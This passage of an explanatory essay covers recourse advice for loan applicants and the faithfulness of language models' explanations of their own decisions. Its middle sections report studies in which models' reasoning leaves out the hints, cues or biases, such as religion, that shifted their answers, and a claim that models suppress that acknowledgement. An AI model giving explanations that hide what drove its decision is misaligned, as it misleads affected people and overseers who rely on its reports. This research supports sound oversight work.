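Here 1/ρ is the average distance by which the advice overshoots the old boundary. If the boundary moves by that distance, about 63% of the advice fails. The derivation assumes that the search for a counterfactual is equally likely to stop at every step, which simplifies the math but is probably not how real programs behave.

Rawal and colleagues also measured directly how often advice fails when a model is replaced. They trained a model, generated advice for the people it classified unfavourably, trained a second model of the same type on different data, and counted how much of the advice no longer worked. For bail records from 1978 and 1980, using the method of Wachter and colleagues, 98% of the advice failed with logistic regression but 0.1% with the larger of two neural networks. The two logistic regressions were right in about 94% and 95% of cases, so their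 accuracy did not reveal the problem. For school students, with the first model trained on data from Jordan and the second on data from Kuwait, between 30% and 100% of the advice failed. That is a severe test, because a lender would not normally replace its model with one from another country.

Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, ran a similar experiment and proposed a remedy called ROAR. Instead of the cheapest change that satisfies the current model, ROAR looks for a change that would still work if the model's weights shifted in the worst possible way within a set limit:

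minimise over x″ the maximum over δ of ℓ(f(x″; w + δ), approve) + λ × c(x, x″)

The current weights are w, and δ is the shift. The loss ℓ is large if the shifted model would refuse the altered application x″. The term c measures the burden of the change on the applicant, and λ sets how much that burden counts. In our example, raising the threshold to 0.65 has the same effect as subtracting about 0.21 from the constant in the formula. A lender that had allowed for a shift of that size would have advised a loan of 8.8. That advice would still have led to approval at the higher threshold, but if the threshold had stayed at 0.60, the applicant would have borrowed 2.1 less than she could have.

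The table gives the results for logistic regression. Cost is the total size of the recommended changes, on a scale that makes the inputs comparable.

| Change in the data | Ordinary advice still valid | Cost | ROAR advice still valid | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit records, after corrections | 54% | 1.02 | 94% | 3.13 |
| Californian small-business loans, over time | 31% | 3.57 | 98% | 3.14 |
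| Portuguese students, from one school to another | 29% | 8.37 | 67% | 10.88 |

ROAR's advice lasted much better, but for the credit records it required changes about three times as large. For the small-business loans it required smaller changes than the ordinary method's advice, probably because the ordinary method searched poorly, since another method found valid advice there that required a change of 1.50 on the same measure.

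None of these percentages should be taken as a general failure rate. For logistic regression on the German credit records, Rawal and colleagues found that 3.9% of the ordinary advice failed, while Upadhyay and colleagues found 46%, with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points between repetitions. The two studies used the same original and corrected datasets and the same basic method, and shared an author. If details of the set-up can change the result this much, a lender needs to test its own advice on its own model updates. Advice may also fail without any change in the data, because König and colleagues cite work in which retraining on the same data was enough to invalidate it.

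### Making advice last

Researchers have since tried to reduce the effort needed to follow robust advice. *Optimal Robust Recourse with Lᵖ-Bounded Model Change* (2025) gives an algorithm that provably finds the robust advice requiring the least effort for a family of models that includes logistic regression, when the possible changes to the model are more restricted than in earlier work. The operator still has to guess how much its model might change.

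A fixed safety margin also eventually stops being enough if conditions keep drifting. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (De Toni, Teso and colleagues, 2024) proves that any such margin will fail under some combination of trend and delay, even if the model never changes. In the paper's simulations, robust advice failed more often when the trend was stronger. Issuing fresh advice when the applicant returns doesn't solve this, because the new steps take time as well. The paper instead proposes forecasting what the applicant's situation will be when she has finished, and choosing steps that work across the range of forecasts. This helps only if the operator can forecast reasonably well.

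Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026) argue in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* that robust advice also pushes people towards the profile of the majority. Advice is most likely to survive a model update in regions where people with good outcomes heavily outnumber those with bad ones, because models that fit the data about equally well tend to agree there. Those regions mostly contain typical members of the largest groups. They tested three robust methods on 39 datasets, in 7,020 runs. In most settings, the more reliably the advice survived an update, the wider the gap between demographic groups in how much people had to change to follow it, after weighting for how often each group was refused. These are correlations, but they fit the theory. Some methods also kept requiring larger changes after the advice had already reached its maximum reliability.

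Ganesh and colleagues object that robust methods leave all the work of making advice last to the person who follows it. A developer usually trains several models before putting one into service, and could pick one that honours the advice already given. If each new model has a probability p of honouring one person's advice, the chance that at least one of k independent models does so is

1 − (1 − p)^k

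With p = 0.5 and five models, this is about 97%. In practice the lender has to use one model for everybody, and a model that keeps the advice valid for one applicant may invalidate it for another. Ganesh and colleagues found that choosing among 10 or 100 models kept more advice valid, though not always all of it, and mostly helped where about half would have stayed valid anyway. The benefit is also limited to the lender that chooses its model this way, whereas robust advice may help with other lenders too. *Setting the Right Expectations* (2023) describes another approach for operators, by Ferrario and Loi, who add counterfactuals to the training data so that they are more likely to remain valid after retraining.

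A lender could also put an expiry date on its advice and promise to approve anyone who follows it by then. This requires no new mathematics, but the lender would bear the risk of having to make loans it had since learned were bad.

### Changing the score or changing the outcome

So far the aim has been to get the model to approve the loan. Freiesleben and colleagues expect recourse to also lead to the applicant repaying it. Our applicant could follow her advice exactly by borrowing 10.9 from this lender and the other 4.1 from somebody else. Her score would rise to 0.601, but she would owe the same total and be no more likely to repay. König and colleagues call this gaming, as opposed to improvement, which changes the actual outcome the model is meant to predict.

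Even an honest applicant's score may improve more than her likelihood of repaying. The lender's formula penalises larger loans because people with larger loans repaid less often in the past. This may be partly because cautious people ask for smaller loans. If so, persuading a less cautious person to borrow 10.9 would not make her as reliable as the people who chose to borrow that amount.

Causal methods try to address this by working out what would happen if the person acted. König and colleagues compare three kinds of recourse, each defined as the easiest change that meets a particular condition. In the table, do(a) means the person takes action a, and t is the required probability of success.

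| Method | Condition | What the operator has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanation | The model approves x′ | The model |
| Causal recourse (Karimi and colleagues) | P(model approves, given x and do(a)) ≥ t | The model, and how the inputs affect each other |
| Improvement-focused recourse (König and colleagues, in earlier work) | P(good outcome, given x and do(a)) ≥ t | How the inputs affect each other and the outcome |

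Causal recourse accounts for how changing one thing affects others. If a degree would also raise a person's income, for instance, she doesn't need separate advice to earn more. But causal recourse is still designed to get her approved, so it can recommend changes that game the model without improving the outcome it predicts. Improvement-focused recourse is designed to improve that outcome, and if the model is accurate, approval will usually follow.

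The difference matters when many people follow the same advice. König and colleagues describe an employer whose model favours applicants with a master's degree in software engineering or high activity on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. People learn something by earning a degree, while GitHub activity is mostly a sign of skill they already have, and software can fake it. If the employer advises people to be more active and many of them fake it, its next model will no longer favour activity, and everyone who followed the advice will have wasted their time.

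König and colleagues tested this in simulations and on data about college students, where the model predicted first-year grades. They refitted the model on a mixture of the original applicants and people who had followed the advice. In the college data, the followers' acceptance rate then fell by nearly 80% for both counterfactual explanations and causal recourse, but did not change for improvement-focused recourse. The researchers had deliberately made gaming the model easier than improving, so the results show how badly such advice can fail but don't measure how often it does.

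Advice meant to make people better qualified can also fail. In one constructed example, an employer's model rejects applicants who have neither a degree nor activity on GitHub, and they are advised to get a degree. A degree makes people more likely to be qualified. But the rejected applicants work less independently than earlier graduates, and by the example's numbers, only about 18% of them are qualified after getting a degree, compared with 55% of earlier graduates. Once these new graduates make up a fifth of the data, the refitted model rejects everyone with a degree.

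The main practical obstacle is the lack of causal knowledge. To tailor advice to one person, the operator needs equations for how the inputs affect one another. A less demanding version needs only a diagram of what causes what, but it relies on average effects, which may not hold for that person. König and colleagues accept that operators rarely have complete causal knowledge. Researchers often lack it too. Rawal and colleagues could test causal recourse on only one of their three datasets, the German credit records, because they had no causal model for the others. On those records, between 0% and 96% of the causal advice failed after the update, depending on the type of model. De Toni and colleagues add that even a perfect causal model can identify the best future action for an individual only if nothing unpredictable happens in the meantime.

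Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out causal models, partly because accurate ones are hard to build and explain. They also had in mind a person checking her file for mistakes, who only needs to know which entries would have changed the decision. For advice about the future, König and colleagues recommend that operators suggest only actions that improve the person's real prospects. A lender with no causal model can still do some of this by judgement, for example by offering our applicant the 10.9 on condition that she doesn't borrow the remaining 4.1 elsewhere.

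## Explanations that a language model gives of itself

Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text and produces new text a few letters or a word at a time. The model reads the whole application, refuses the loan, and writes that 15 is a lot to borrow on an income of 40 and that the applicant has missed a payment. The lender gets this explanation in ordinary English, without running SHAP or searching for a counterfactual. But the model produced it the same way it produces any other text, so the explanation can read well without giving the actual reasons for the refusal.

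### Three texts that look alike

An explanation from a language model can be any of three texts, and a letter that quotes one of them may not state which it is:

- Reasoning written before the answer, usually called a chain of thought. Developers now train many models to write out long working before they answer. The model produces its answer with this working in front of it, so the working can affect the answer.
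- A summary of that reasoning. According to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), users of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models see only a short summary, which a cheaper and less capable model typically writes.
- A justification written after the answer. It cannot have affected the decision, because the model had already made it. The lender could even ask a different model to write it, in which case the writer has no access to whatever went on inside the model that decided.

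Most tests of faithfulness use the full reasoning, which the applicant is the least likely to receive.

### The hint test

Nobody has a list of a language model's true reasons to compare its explanation with. Researchers get around this by supplying a reason themselves and checking whether the explanation includes it. For loan applications the test would go like this:

1. Run the model on each application and record the decision.
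2. Add a cue that should make no difference, such as a note that a colleague expects a refusal, and run the model again.
3. Keep only the cases where the decision changed to the one the cue suggested.
4. Count how many explanations in those cases acknowledge the cue.

Suppose the cue changes the decision in 200 of 1,000 applications, and 50 of those 200 explanations mention it. The acknowledgement rate is 50 / 200, or 25%. The rate excludes the other 800 applications because an explanation need not mention a cue that had no effect. In 150 cases, or 15% of all applications, the cue changed the decision but the explanation didn't mention it. If a cue rarely changes decisions, this percentage is small even when the acknowledgement rate is very low.

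Chance can distort the rate. If the model's decisions vary between runs, some of the 200 decisions would have changed without the cue. Suppose 40 of them would have, and none of those 40 explanations mentions the cue. Those explanations left out nothing relevant, so the true rate excludes them and is 50 / 160, or about 31%.

### What hint tests have found

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a 2023 test in which Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to the prompts for a set of hard reasoning tasks. For example, they attributed an answer to an authority or arranged the correct answers in the sample questions in a pattern. The models' answers shifted towards the bias, but their reasoning didn't mention it.

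In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues applied the test to two models trained to reason at length, adding six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. By Young's account, when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that included it, so an applicant shouldn't assume that a long explanation is complete.

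Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 498 questions and hints pointing to a randomly chosen wrong answer. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, not counting a hint that only reordered the options. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's size was a poor guide to its rate. The kind of hint also made a large difference:

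| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Tags in the question give this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Somebody got this answer by unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

Hints that involve breaking rules appeared in the reasoning most often, and hints that involve social pressure appeared least often. This is unfortunate for a loan applicant, because her file is much more likely to contain a note about a colleague's opinion or the lender's previous decision than information obtained by breaking rules.

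The increase since 2025 is hard to interpret. DeepSeek-R1, which both studies tested, acknowledged 74.8% of the hints in Young's version and 39% in Chen and colleagues'. Young suggests that the newer hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that the two studies judged acknowledgement differently. The method of judging alone can change the result considerably. Young's main judge, a language model, decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second procedure accepted any reasoning that contained certain keywords and sent only the rest to a panel of models. For Qwen3.5-27B, the main judge found acknowledgement in 68.3% of cases and the second procedure in 98.9%. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) uses a stricter rule, under which mentioning the cue doesn't count as acknowledgement unless the reasoning gives it as the reason for the answer.

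By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young concludes that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement in their answers. There may be a simpler explanation, since the prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, and a reply of little more than a letter has no room to mention a hint. Either way, someone who received only the final answer would have missed most of these acknowledgements.

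A test from August 2026 covers larger and newer models and is closer to how a lender might use them. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, cues about what a user prefers, such as liberal or conservative politics. The cue was either in the user's message or in a file that a software tool had returned. It either stated the preference outright or left the model to infer it from emails, notes and similar material. They counted how often the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer, and combined this with how often answers followed the cue:

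hidden adoption = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those that acknowledge it)

With the invented loan figures, this gives 0.20 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.15, the same 15% as before. In all 15 models, hidden adoption was 3 to 21 percentage points higher when the cue came from a tool. Acknowledgement was also lower in every model when the cue was implicit. A lender's model would probably get most of its information from retrieved files, where these results are worst. However, some of the hidden adoption may be coincidence, because each cue favoured one of two opposing sides and an answer could have favoured that side without the cue.

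Instructing the models to attribute each piece of information to its source didn't reliably help. It narrowed the difference between messages and tools in seven models and widened it in four. In some of the seven, the difference narrowed mainly because hidden adoption from messages increased. Gema and colleagues also had another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, look for tailored answers. Given one case with tailoring and one without, it would score the tailored one higher 71% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Showing it the reasoning as well as the answer raised this by at most two percentage points.

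### Unmentioned factors in loan decisions

Planted hints are artificial and rarely appear in real loan files. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that models also produce reasoning that rationalises an unstated bias when asked ordinary questions. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues looked for such biases in decisions on loans, job interviews and university admissions.

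The researchers had a language model propose factors that might matter and, for each one, write two versions of each application that differed only in that factor. Then they ran seven models on both versions. A factor counted as an unmentioned bias if it shifted decisions in one direction by more than chance would explain and the reasoning cited it in no more than 30% of the pairs where the decision changed. "Bias" here means a systematic shift, which may or may not be unfair.

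Claude Sonnet 4 refused one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It explained the refusal by describing the ratio of debt to income as an insurmountable problem, but explained the approval by saying that good credit outweighed the same ratio. Neither explanation cited religion. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. Five of the seven models favoured women by about 1.5 to 2.8 points, and two favoured applications written in a formal tone by 3.3 and 4.4 points.

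Each of the two explanations about debt is plausible when read alone. Only someone who can compare them can see the problem, and an applicant receives just one. However, an effect of 3.7 points is a net change of 37 decisions in 1,000, so for any particular applicant the sentence about religion probably made no difference. The applications were synthetic, and the rewritten versions may sometimes have changed more than the intended factor. For a third of the detected effects, the 95% confidence interval included zero.

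### Asking the model what would have changed its decision

The counterfactuals in the previous section came from a search that ran the lender's model many times. If the model is a language model, the lender could instead ask it what would have led to a different decision. The lender can easily check the answer by making the suggested change and running the model again.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, asked seven models to make predictions in three small tasks and to suggest changes to the input that would alter those predictions. In one task, the model predicted from a person's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. Each task had only 1,600 to 1,936 possible inputs, so the researchers could run the model on all of them and find the smallest change that altered each prediction. They tested every suggested change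 in a fresh session, so that the original prediction could not influence the new one.

When the models were asked only for a change that would alter the prediction, their suggestions usually worked but changed far more than necessary. Suggestions from OpenAI's o3 worked every time. But when it had to describe a house worth more than $1.5 million, 46% of its suggestions were the largest house the data allowed, with five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet. On average across the models and tasks, only 2.9% of the suggestions were the smallest possible change.

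When the researchers asked for the smallest change, the suggestions were often too small to work. On the income task, the share of suggestions that changed the prediction fell from 97% to 36%. The suggestions matched the smallest working change 14.9% of the time on average, and no model exceeded 32% on any task.

In our example, suppose the language model makes the same decisions as the old formula, so that it would approve a loan of up to 10.9. An explanation that the applicant would have got a loan of 5 would be true, but if she relied on it, she would borrow 5.9 less than she could have. If the explanation were instead that she would have got a loan of 14, it would be false, because her probability of repayment would be only 0.52. She might then reapply for 14 and be refused again.

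Mayne and colleagues ruled out some explanations for these failures. One model's predictions were stable across 50 rewordings of the task, and 91.4% of its failed suggestions failed under every wording. The models that reason at length could identify the closest of four cases almost perfectly. But in the 30 reasoning texts the researchers read from one such model, it never tried to predict its own answer for the altered case. Instructing it to do so raised its success rate only from 21.4% to 23.3%. Training rewards models for predicting text and solving problems, and the researchers point out that it provides little incentive to learn how they would behave in a separate session.

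These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. Either way, a lender can test a model's suggestion by running the altered application before it sends the letter. If the suggestion fails, the lender can use the search described in the previous section.

### Explanations that help to predict decisions

Mayne also led a later study with more encouraging results. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, object that hint tests work only on models that fall for hints, which newer models do less and less. Their own test is whether an explanation helps somebody predict the model's decisions on similar cases. A second model sees a case, the first model's answer and a slightly different case, and predicts the answer to the different case. It does this once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement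 that the explanation achieves:

score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the explanation adds 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, so the score is 30%. The test covered 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 7,000 pairs of cases on subjects such as heart disease and income. All 18 models' explanations helped, with average scores ranging from 11% to 37%.

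Part of this benefit could come from any sensible explanation, so the researchers replaced each model's explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The score fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and by less for the other four families. A model's own explanation therefore contained something that an unrelated model's didn't, even when the unrelated model was stronger. But the unrelated model's explanation still provided about nine tenths of the benefit, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from knowing how a sensible model would treat such a case.

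Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, reached a similar conclusion using yes/no questions, and found that explanations improved predictions by people as well as by models. For the models making predictions, justifications written after the answer helped slightly more than step-by-step reasoning. So a justification that played no part in one decision can still help predict the next.

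Some explanations can be bad even when average scores are good. In the study by Mayne, Kang and colleagues, between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car go straight on, citing the principle of not taking active measures, but swerved when the researchers swapped the men and women.

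These results are consistent with those on loans. An explanation that gets the income, loan and missed payments right will predict most decisions, and omitting a factor that shifts approvals by 3.7 points will hardly lower its score. Such an explanation is good enough for someone who wants to know how the lender treats applications like hers, but not for someone who suspects that her religion affected the decision.

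### Training models to explain themselves

If models don't learn to describe themselves in ordinary training, developers could train them to do it. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) used existing techniques to work out what a model's internal parts represented, how those parts affected each other and how much particular words in the input influenced the output. They then trained models to describe these findings in plain language. After tens of thousands of examples, the models could also answer some new questions of the same kind. Training a model to explain itself generally worked better than training a different model to explain it, even a much more capable one.

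This approach is promising because the influence of particular words is close to what our applicant wants to know. However, the training can only teach a model to reproduce what the analysis techniques find, so any errors in those techniques would carry over to its explanations. The lender would also need access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a model over the internet doesn't normally have.

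Young describes another approach, by Lyu and colleagues, in which a language model translates a question into a computer program and the program works out the answer. The program is a faithful account of how the system got from the translation to the answer. This approach doesn't work for open-ended questions, but loan decisions are a good candidate. The language model could extract the income, loan and missed payments from the applicant's documents and leave the decision to the old formula. The applicant would have to check only whether the model had extracted the right figures.

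### Incomplete reasons and false reasons

An explanation that omits a cue may still be accurate about the reasons it gives. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that hint tests mistake incomplete explanations for unfaithful ones. A person asked why she chose a restaurant might mention the food and forget that a friend had recommended it, but the food would still be one of her reasons.

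The study had models produce many explanations for the same case and measured how often at least one mentioned the cue. When the cue was a professor's opinion, one small model's rate rose to nearly 90% with 16 attempts, while two other models stayed below 50%. For other cues, such as answers hidden in the question's formatting, more attempts hardly raised the rate.

This shows that the small model could often produce the missing reason, but the 90% figure makes it look more reliable than it is. If each explanation independently had a 13% chance of including the cue, at least one of 16 would include it about 89% of the time. An applicant gets only one explanation, so her chance of seeing the cue would be 13%.

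*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) gives a definition that separates the two problems. The reasoning is complete if the original input provides almost no further information about the answer to somebody who has read the reasoning:

I(answer; input | reasoning) ≈ 0

Mutual information, written I, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If someone who has read the reasoning could guess the decision better by also knowing the applicant's religion, the reasoning is incomplete. The framework also requires that the answer depend on the reasoning. Researchers can test this by altering the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes. Young reports that Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models, by cutting the reasoning short or inserting mistakes, and found that the effect varied considerably between tasks.

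A low acknowledgement rate therefore doesn't prove the stated reasons false, as the objection says. But a hidden cue can also work through the stated reasons. *Thought Branches* (2025) raises the possibility that a hint acts as a subtle bias that accumulates during the reasoning. The two applications that differed only in religion could be an example. The model may well have refused the application because of the debt ratio, in the sense that it would have approved an applicant with less debt, but the weight it gave the debt seems to have depended on religion. Its explanation would then give the applicant a true reason but omit the one she could object to.

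### What one explanation shows about one decision

The invented hint test can also show how much our applicant learns if her explanation doesn't mention a factor she is worried about. The cue changed 200 of 1,000 decisions, so before she reads the explanation, the chance that it changed hers is 20%. If explanations mention the cue in only 25% of the cases where it had an effect, and never in the others, 950 don't mention it, and the cue changed the decision in 150 of those. Her chance is now 150 / 950, or about 16%, so she has learned very little. If the acknowledgement rate were 90%, 820 explanations wouldn't mention the cue, it would have changed the decision in only 20 of those, and her chance would fall to about 2%. She would need to know the acknowledgement rate for the lender's own model and for the factor she is worried about, and the lender is unlikely to have measured it.

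She learns more from what the explanation does mention. If it cites her religion or her neighbourhood, she has a specific reason to question the decision, though the model may have mentioned that factor without relying on it. The large loan and the missed payment are reasonable guesses at what mattered. She can ask the lender to test them by running her application again with a smaller loan, so that she doesn't have to rely on the model's explanation.

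She can also check the facts in the text against her own records. If the explanation refers to two missed payments and she has missed one, either her file is wrong or the model misread it, and the lender's log of inputs would show which.

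## What people learn from explanations in experiments

Even a faithful explanation only helps our applicant if she can use it. She might finish the lender's letter feeling that she understands the refusal, without noticing that the missed payment belongs to somebody else. Experiments on explanations measure different things, and people can do well on one and badly on another:

- Feeling informed: she reports that the letter explained the refusal and that she trusts the process.
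- Predicting the system: she can work out that the lender would also refuse her a loan of 12, because her probability of repayment would be only 0.57.
- Telling right decisions from wrong ones: she notices a mistake in her file, or correctly concludes that there isn't one.
- Acting well afterwards: she contests the refusal if it is wrong, and otherwise asks for a loan she can get.

Hong and Roth found that explanations helped people predict a language model's answers. This finding concerns only prediction, and someone can predict well which loans a lender will refuse without knowing whether the lender weighs the factors in its decisions sensibly.

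Reinhard, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction*, screened 853 papers and reviewed 107 experiments. They distinguish three kinds of effects: people's perceptions, such as trust and understanding; their responses, such as relying on the system; and the consequences, such as whether they find errors. In their view, research has not yet connected these into a clear account of cause and effect.

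Experiments also differ in whose position the participants take. In many, they act as a loan officer, who receives advice from an AI system on one case after another and makes the final decision. An affected person gets only one decision and can't compare it with other cases, but she knows things about her life that the officer doesn't. Results for one group may not hold for the other.

### Judging answers that people cannot check

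In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied people who had to judge a language model's answers but could not work out the answers themselves. The participants were using advice rather than being subject to a decision, but a loan applicant who cannot see inside the lender's system has a similar problem.

The researchers recruited high-school graduates online and assigned 25 to each of five groups. Every participant saw eight hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from an Indian engineering entrance exam, each with an answer from the model DeepSeek R1. Four of the eight answers were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned an extra 25 cents for every correct judgement.

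One group saw only the answers. Another also saw R1's full reasoning, and a third saw a summary of it. The fourth group saw a one-sided explanation, in which a different model, DeepSeek V3, argued that the answer was correct. The fifth saw arguments from DeepSeek V3 both for and against the answer. The main measure was

false-trust rate = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

If a participant accepts five answers and two of them are wrong, her rate is 40%.

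| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False-trust rate | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.8% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 56.2% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.4% |
| Reasons for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

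In Palod and colleagues' experiment, reasoning and one-sided explanations both gave people some information, although participants still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Compared with people who saw no explanation, those who saw a one-sided explanation accepted about 14 more of every 100 right answers and 4 more of every 100 wrong ones. Those who saw the full reasoning accepted about 15 more right answers and no more wrong ones. The false-trust rate was highest among people who saw no explanation, which the researchers acknowledge in a footnote and attribute to participants' limited knowledge. They nevertheless conclude that reasoning and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, and that only reasons for and against improve their judgement.

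The advantage of giving reasons both for and against an answer is also uncertain. The share of wrong answers that people accepted fell from 54.2% to 46.9%, but each percentage comes from only about 100 judgements, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The paper's main text reports no significance tests. The idea is still sensible, because it gives readers an argument against the answer to weigh. Our applicant's letter might add that half of the people with her score would be expected to repay. The lender has little incentive to include this, since it weakens the case for refusing her.

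The false-trust rate also depends on how often the system is wrong. If *w* is the share of answers that are wrong, *a* the share of right answers that people accept, and *b* the share of wrong answers that they accept, then

false-trust rate = *w* × *b* / (*w* × *b* + (1 − *w*) × *a*)

The model in the experiment was wrong half the time (*w* = 0.5). If it had been wrong only 10% of the time and people had behaved the same way, the false-trust rate with one-sided explanations would have been 8% instead of 43.9%, although people would have been no better at spotting errors. An operator could therefore report a low false-trust rate for an accurate system whose explanations don't help anyone recognise its mistakes. *b*, the share of wrong answers that people trust, is more relevant to a person who receives one of those mistakes.

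### Feeling informed

The same experiment shows why people's ratings of explanations are a poor substitute for a test of their judgement. In 83% of cases, participants said the one-sided explanations helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the full reasoning. But the model that wrote the one-sided explanations had not produced the answers.

When people found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers, and 55.8% of their judgements were correct. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6%, and 66.7% of their judgements were correct. Most of the answers with reasoning that people found unhelpful were wrong, so people may have taken muddled reasoning as a sign of a wrong answer. By contrast, people given reasons for and against judged more accurately when they found the explanation helpful (64.0% correct) than when they found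 it unhelpful (50.9%).

Other studies also suggest that people cannot easily recognise a good explanation. Palod and colleagues report that, in a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues, people rated a language model's unfaithful explanations just as trustworthy as faithful ones when they saw them separately, as an applicant would. Byrne attributes part of the problem to the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to overestimate how well they understand how things work.

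### How closely people read explanations

An explanation can help people notice an error only if they read it. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues planned to study how the presentation of explanations affects trust, but found that many participants hardly looked at the explanations (*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, 2025).

Participants saw records of real Portuguese university students and predicted whether each would graduate or drop out, supposedly so that struggling students could get extra help. For each of 15 students, they made a first prediction, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final prediction. The researchers had limited the AI's accuracy to about 73%. Of the 283 people in the analysis, 72 saw no explanation. The others saw how much each factor had counted towards the AI's suggestion, shown as coloured highlighting in the student's record, a bar chart or a text.

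In the later rounds of the study, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation telling participants to choose the clearly wrong option. Of those who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed it. Across the study, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and explanation in 44.8% of cases.

This was a harsh test because all participants had already chosen the correct answer for that student and the AI agreed with them, so they had little reason to read on. In general, people took about 46% less time over their final choice when the AI agreed with their first one. A text explanation roughly quadrupled the time they took compared with no explanation, while highlighting less than doubled it. Spillner and colleagues concluded that their hidden instruction was a poor measure of whether people took the task seriously.

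Participants chose correctly 65.5% of the time before they saw the AI's suggestion and 72.3% afterwards. These figures include people who saw no explanation, so they don't show that explanations caused the improvement. Participants would have done about as well by copying the AI every time, although people who are supposed to catch a system's mistakes should improve on its results.

An applicant would probably read a letter about her own loan more carefully than these participants read about their twelfth student, because she has more at stake and, if she expected to get the loan, already disagrees with the system. But the loan officer who is supposed to check the refusal before it goes out may well have been through many cases by then, and if his first impression matches the system's decision, he may hardly look at the explanation.

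### When explanations protect a wrong score

*Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the person checking an AI system has the evidence needed to correct it. The study's 218 participants, who were interested in personnel selection, rated six job applicants using each applicant's CV and a suitability score from the system. The score was accurate for three applicants and 40% too low for the other three. Half the participants also received explanations of the scores.

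The researchers expected explanations to make the errors easier to notice, because participants could compare the reasons with the CV. Participants' ratings did move away from the inaccurate scores, but less so among those who saw explanations. When the scores were accurate, explanations made little difference. The researchers measured how far each rating was from the system's score, so they could detect partial influence that a choice between accepting and rejecting would miss.

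All the inaccurate scores were too low, so the explanations disadvantaged suitable applicants, even though the recruiters who saw them may have felt better informed. Operators therefore can't assume that explaining a system to their own staff will protect the people the staff make decisions about.

This result adds to existing research on overreliance, which means following a system when it is wrong. Bansal and colleagues reported in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to agree with an AI system whether or not it was correct. Palod and colleagues report that Kim and colleagues found the same in 2025 for language models answering general-knowledge questions.

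### What differs when explanations help

Explanations do sometimes help people detect errors. Hunsicker and colleagues cite the original LIME paper by Ribeiro and colleagues as an example. In that paper, an explanation gives the word "Posting" as a reason for classifying an online post as being about atheism. People can see that this is a bad reason without knowing whether the post was really about atheism. By contrast, the reasons given for a job applicant's low score may refer to real entries in the CV and look sensible, even if the system has weighed them badly.

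Kim and colleagues also found that people relied less on a language model's wrong answers when the model provided sources or its explanation contained inconsistencies. A fluent argument without sources or inconsistencies to check may only give readers more reasons to agree.

The results for different levels of knowledge in the experiment by Palod and colleagues partly fit this. One-sided explanations raised the share of correct judgements from 47.4% to 61.0% among people who thought they might solve a problem with more time, but only from 46.7% to 51.2% among those who could not solve it. Summaries of the reasoning, however, helped people who could not solve the problem more than those who thought they might. The comparison is only suggestive because the subgroups are small and participants assessed their own knowledge.

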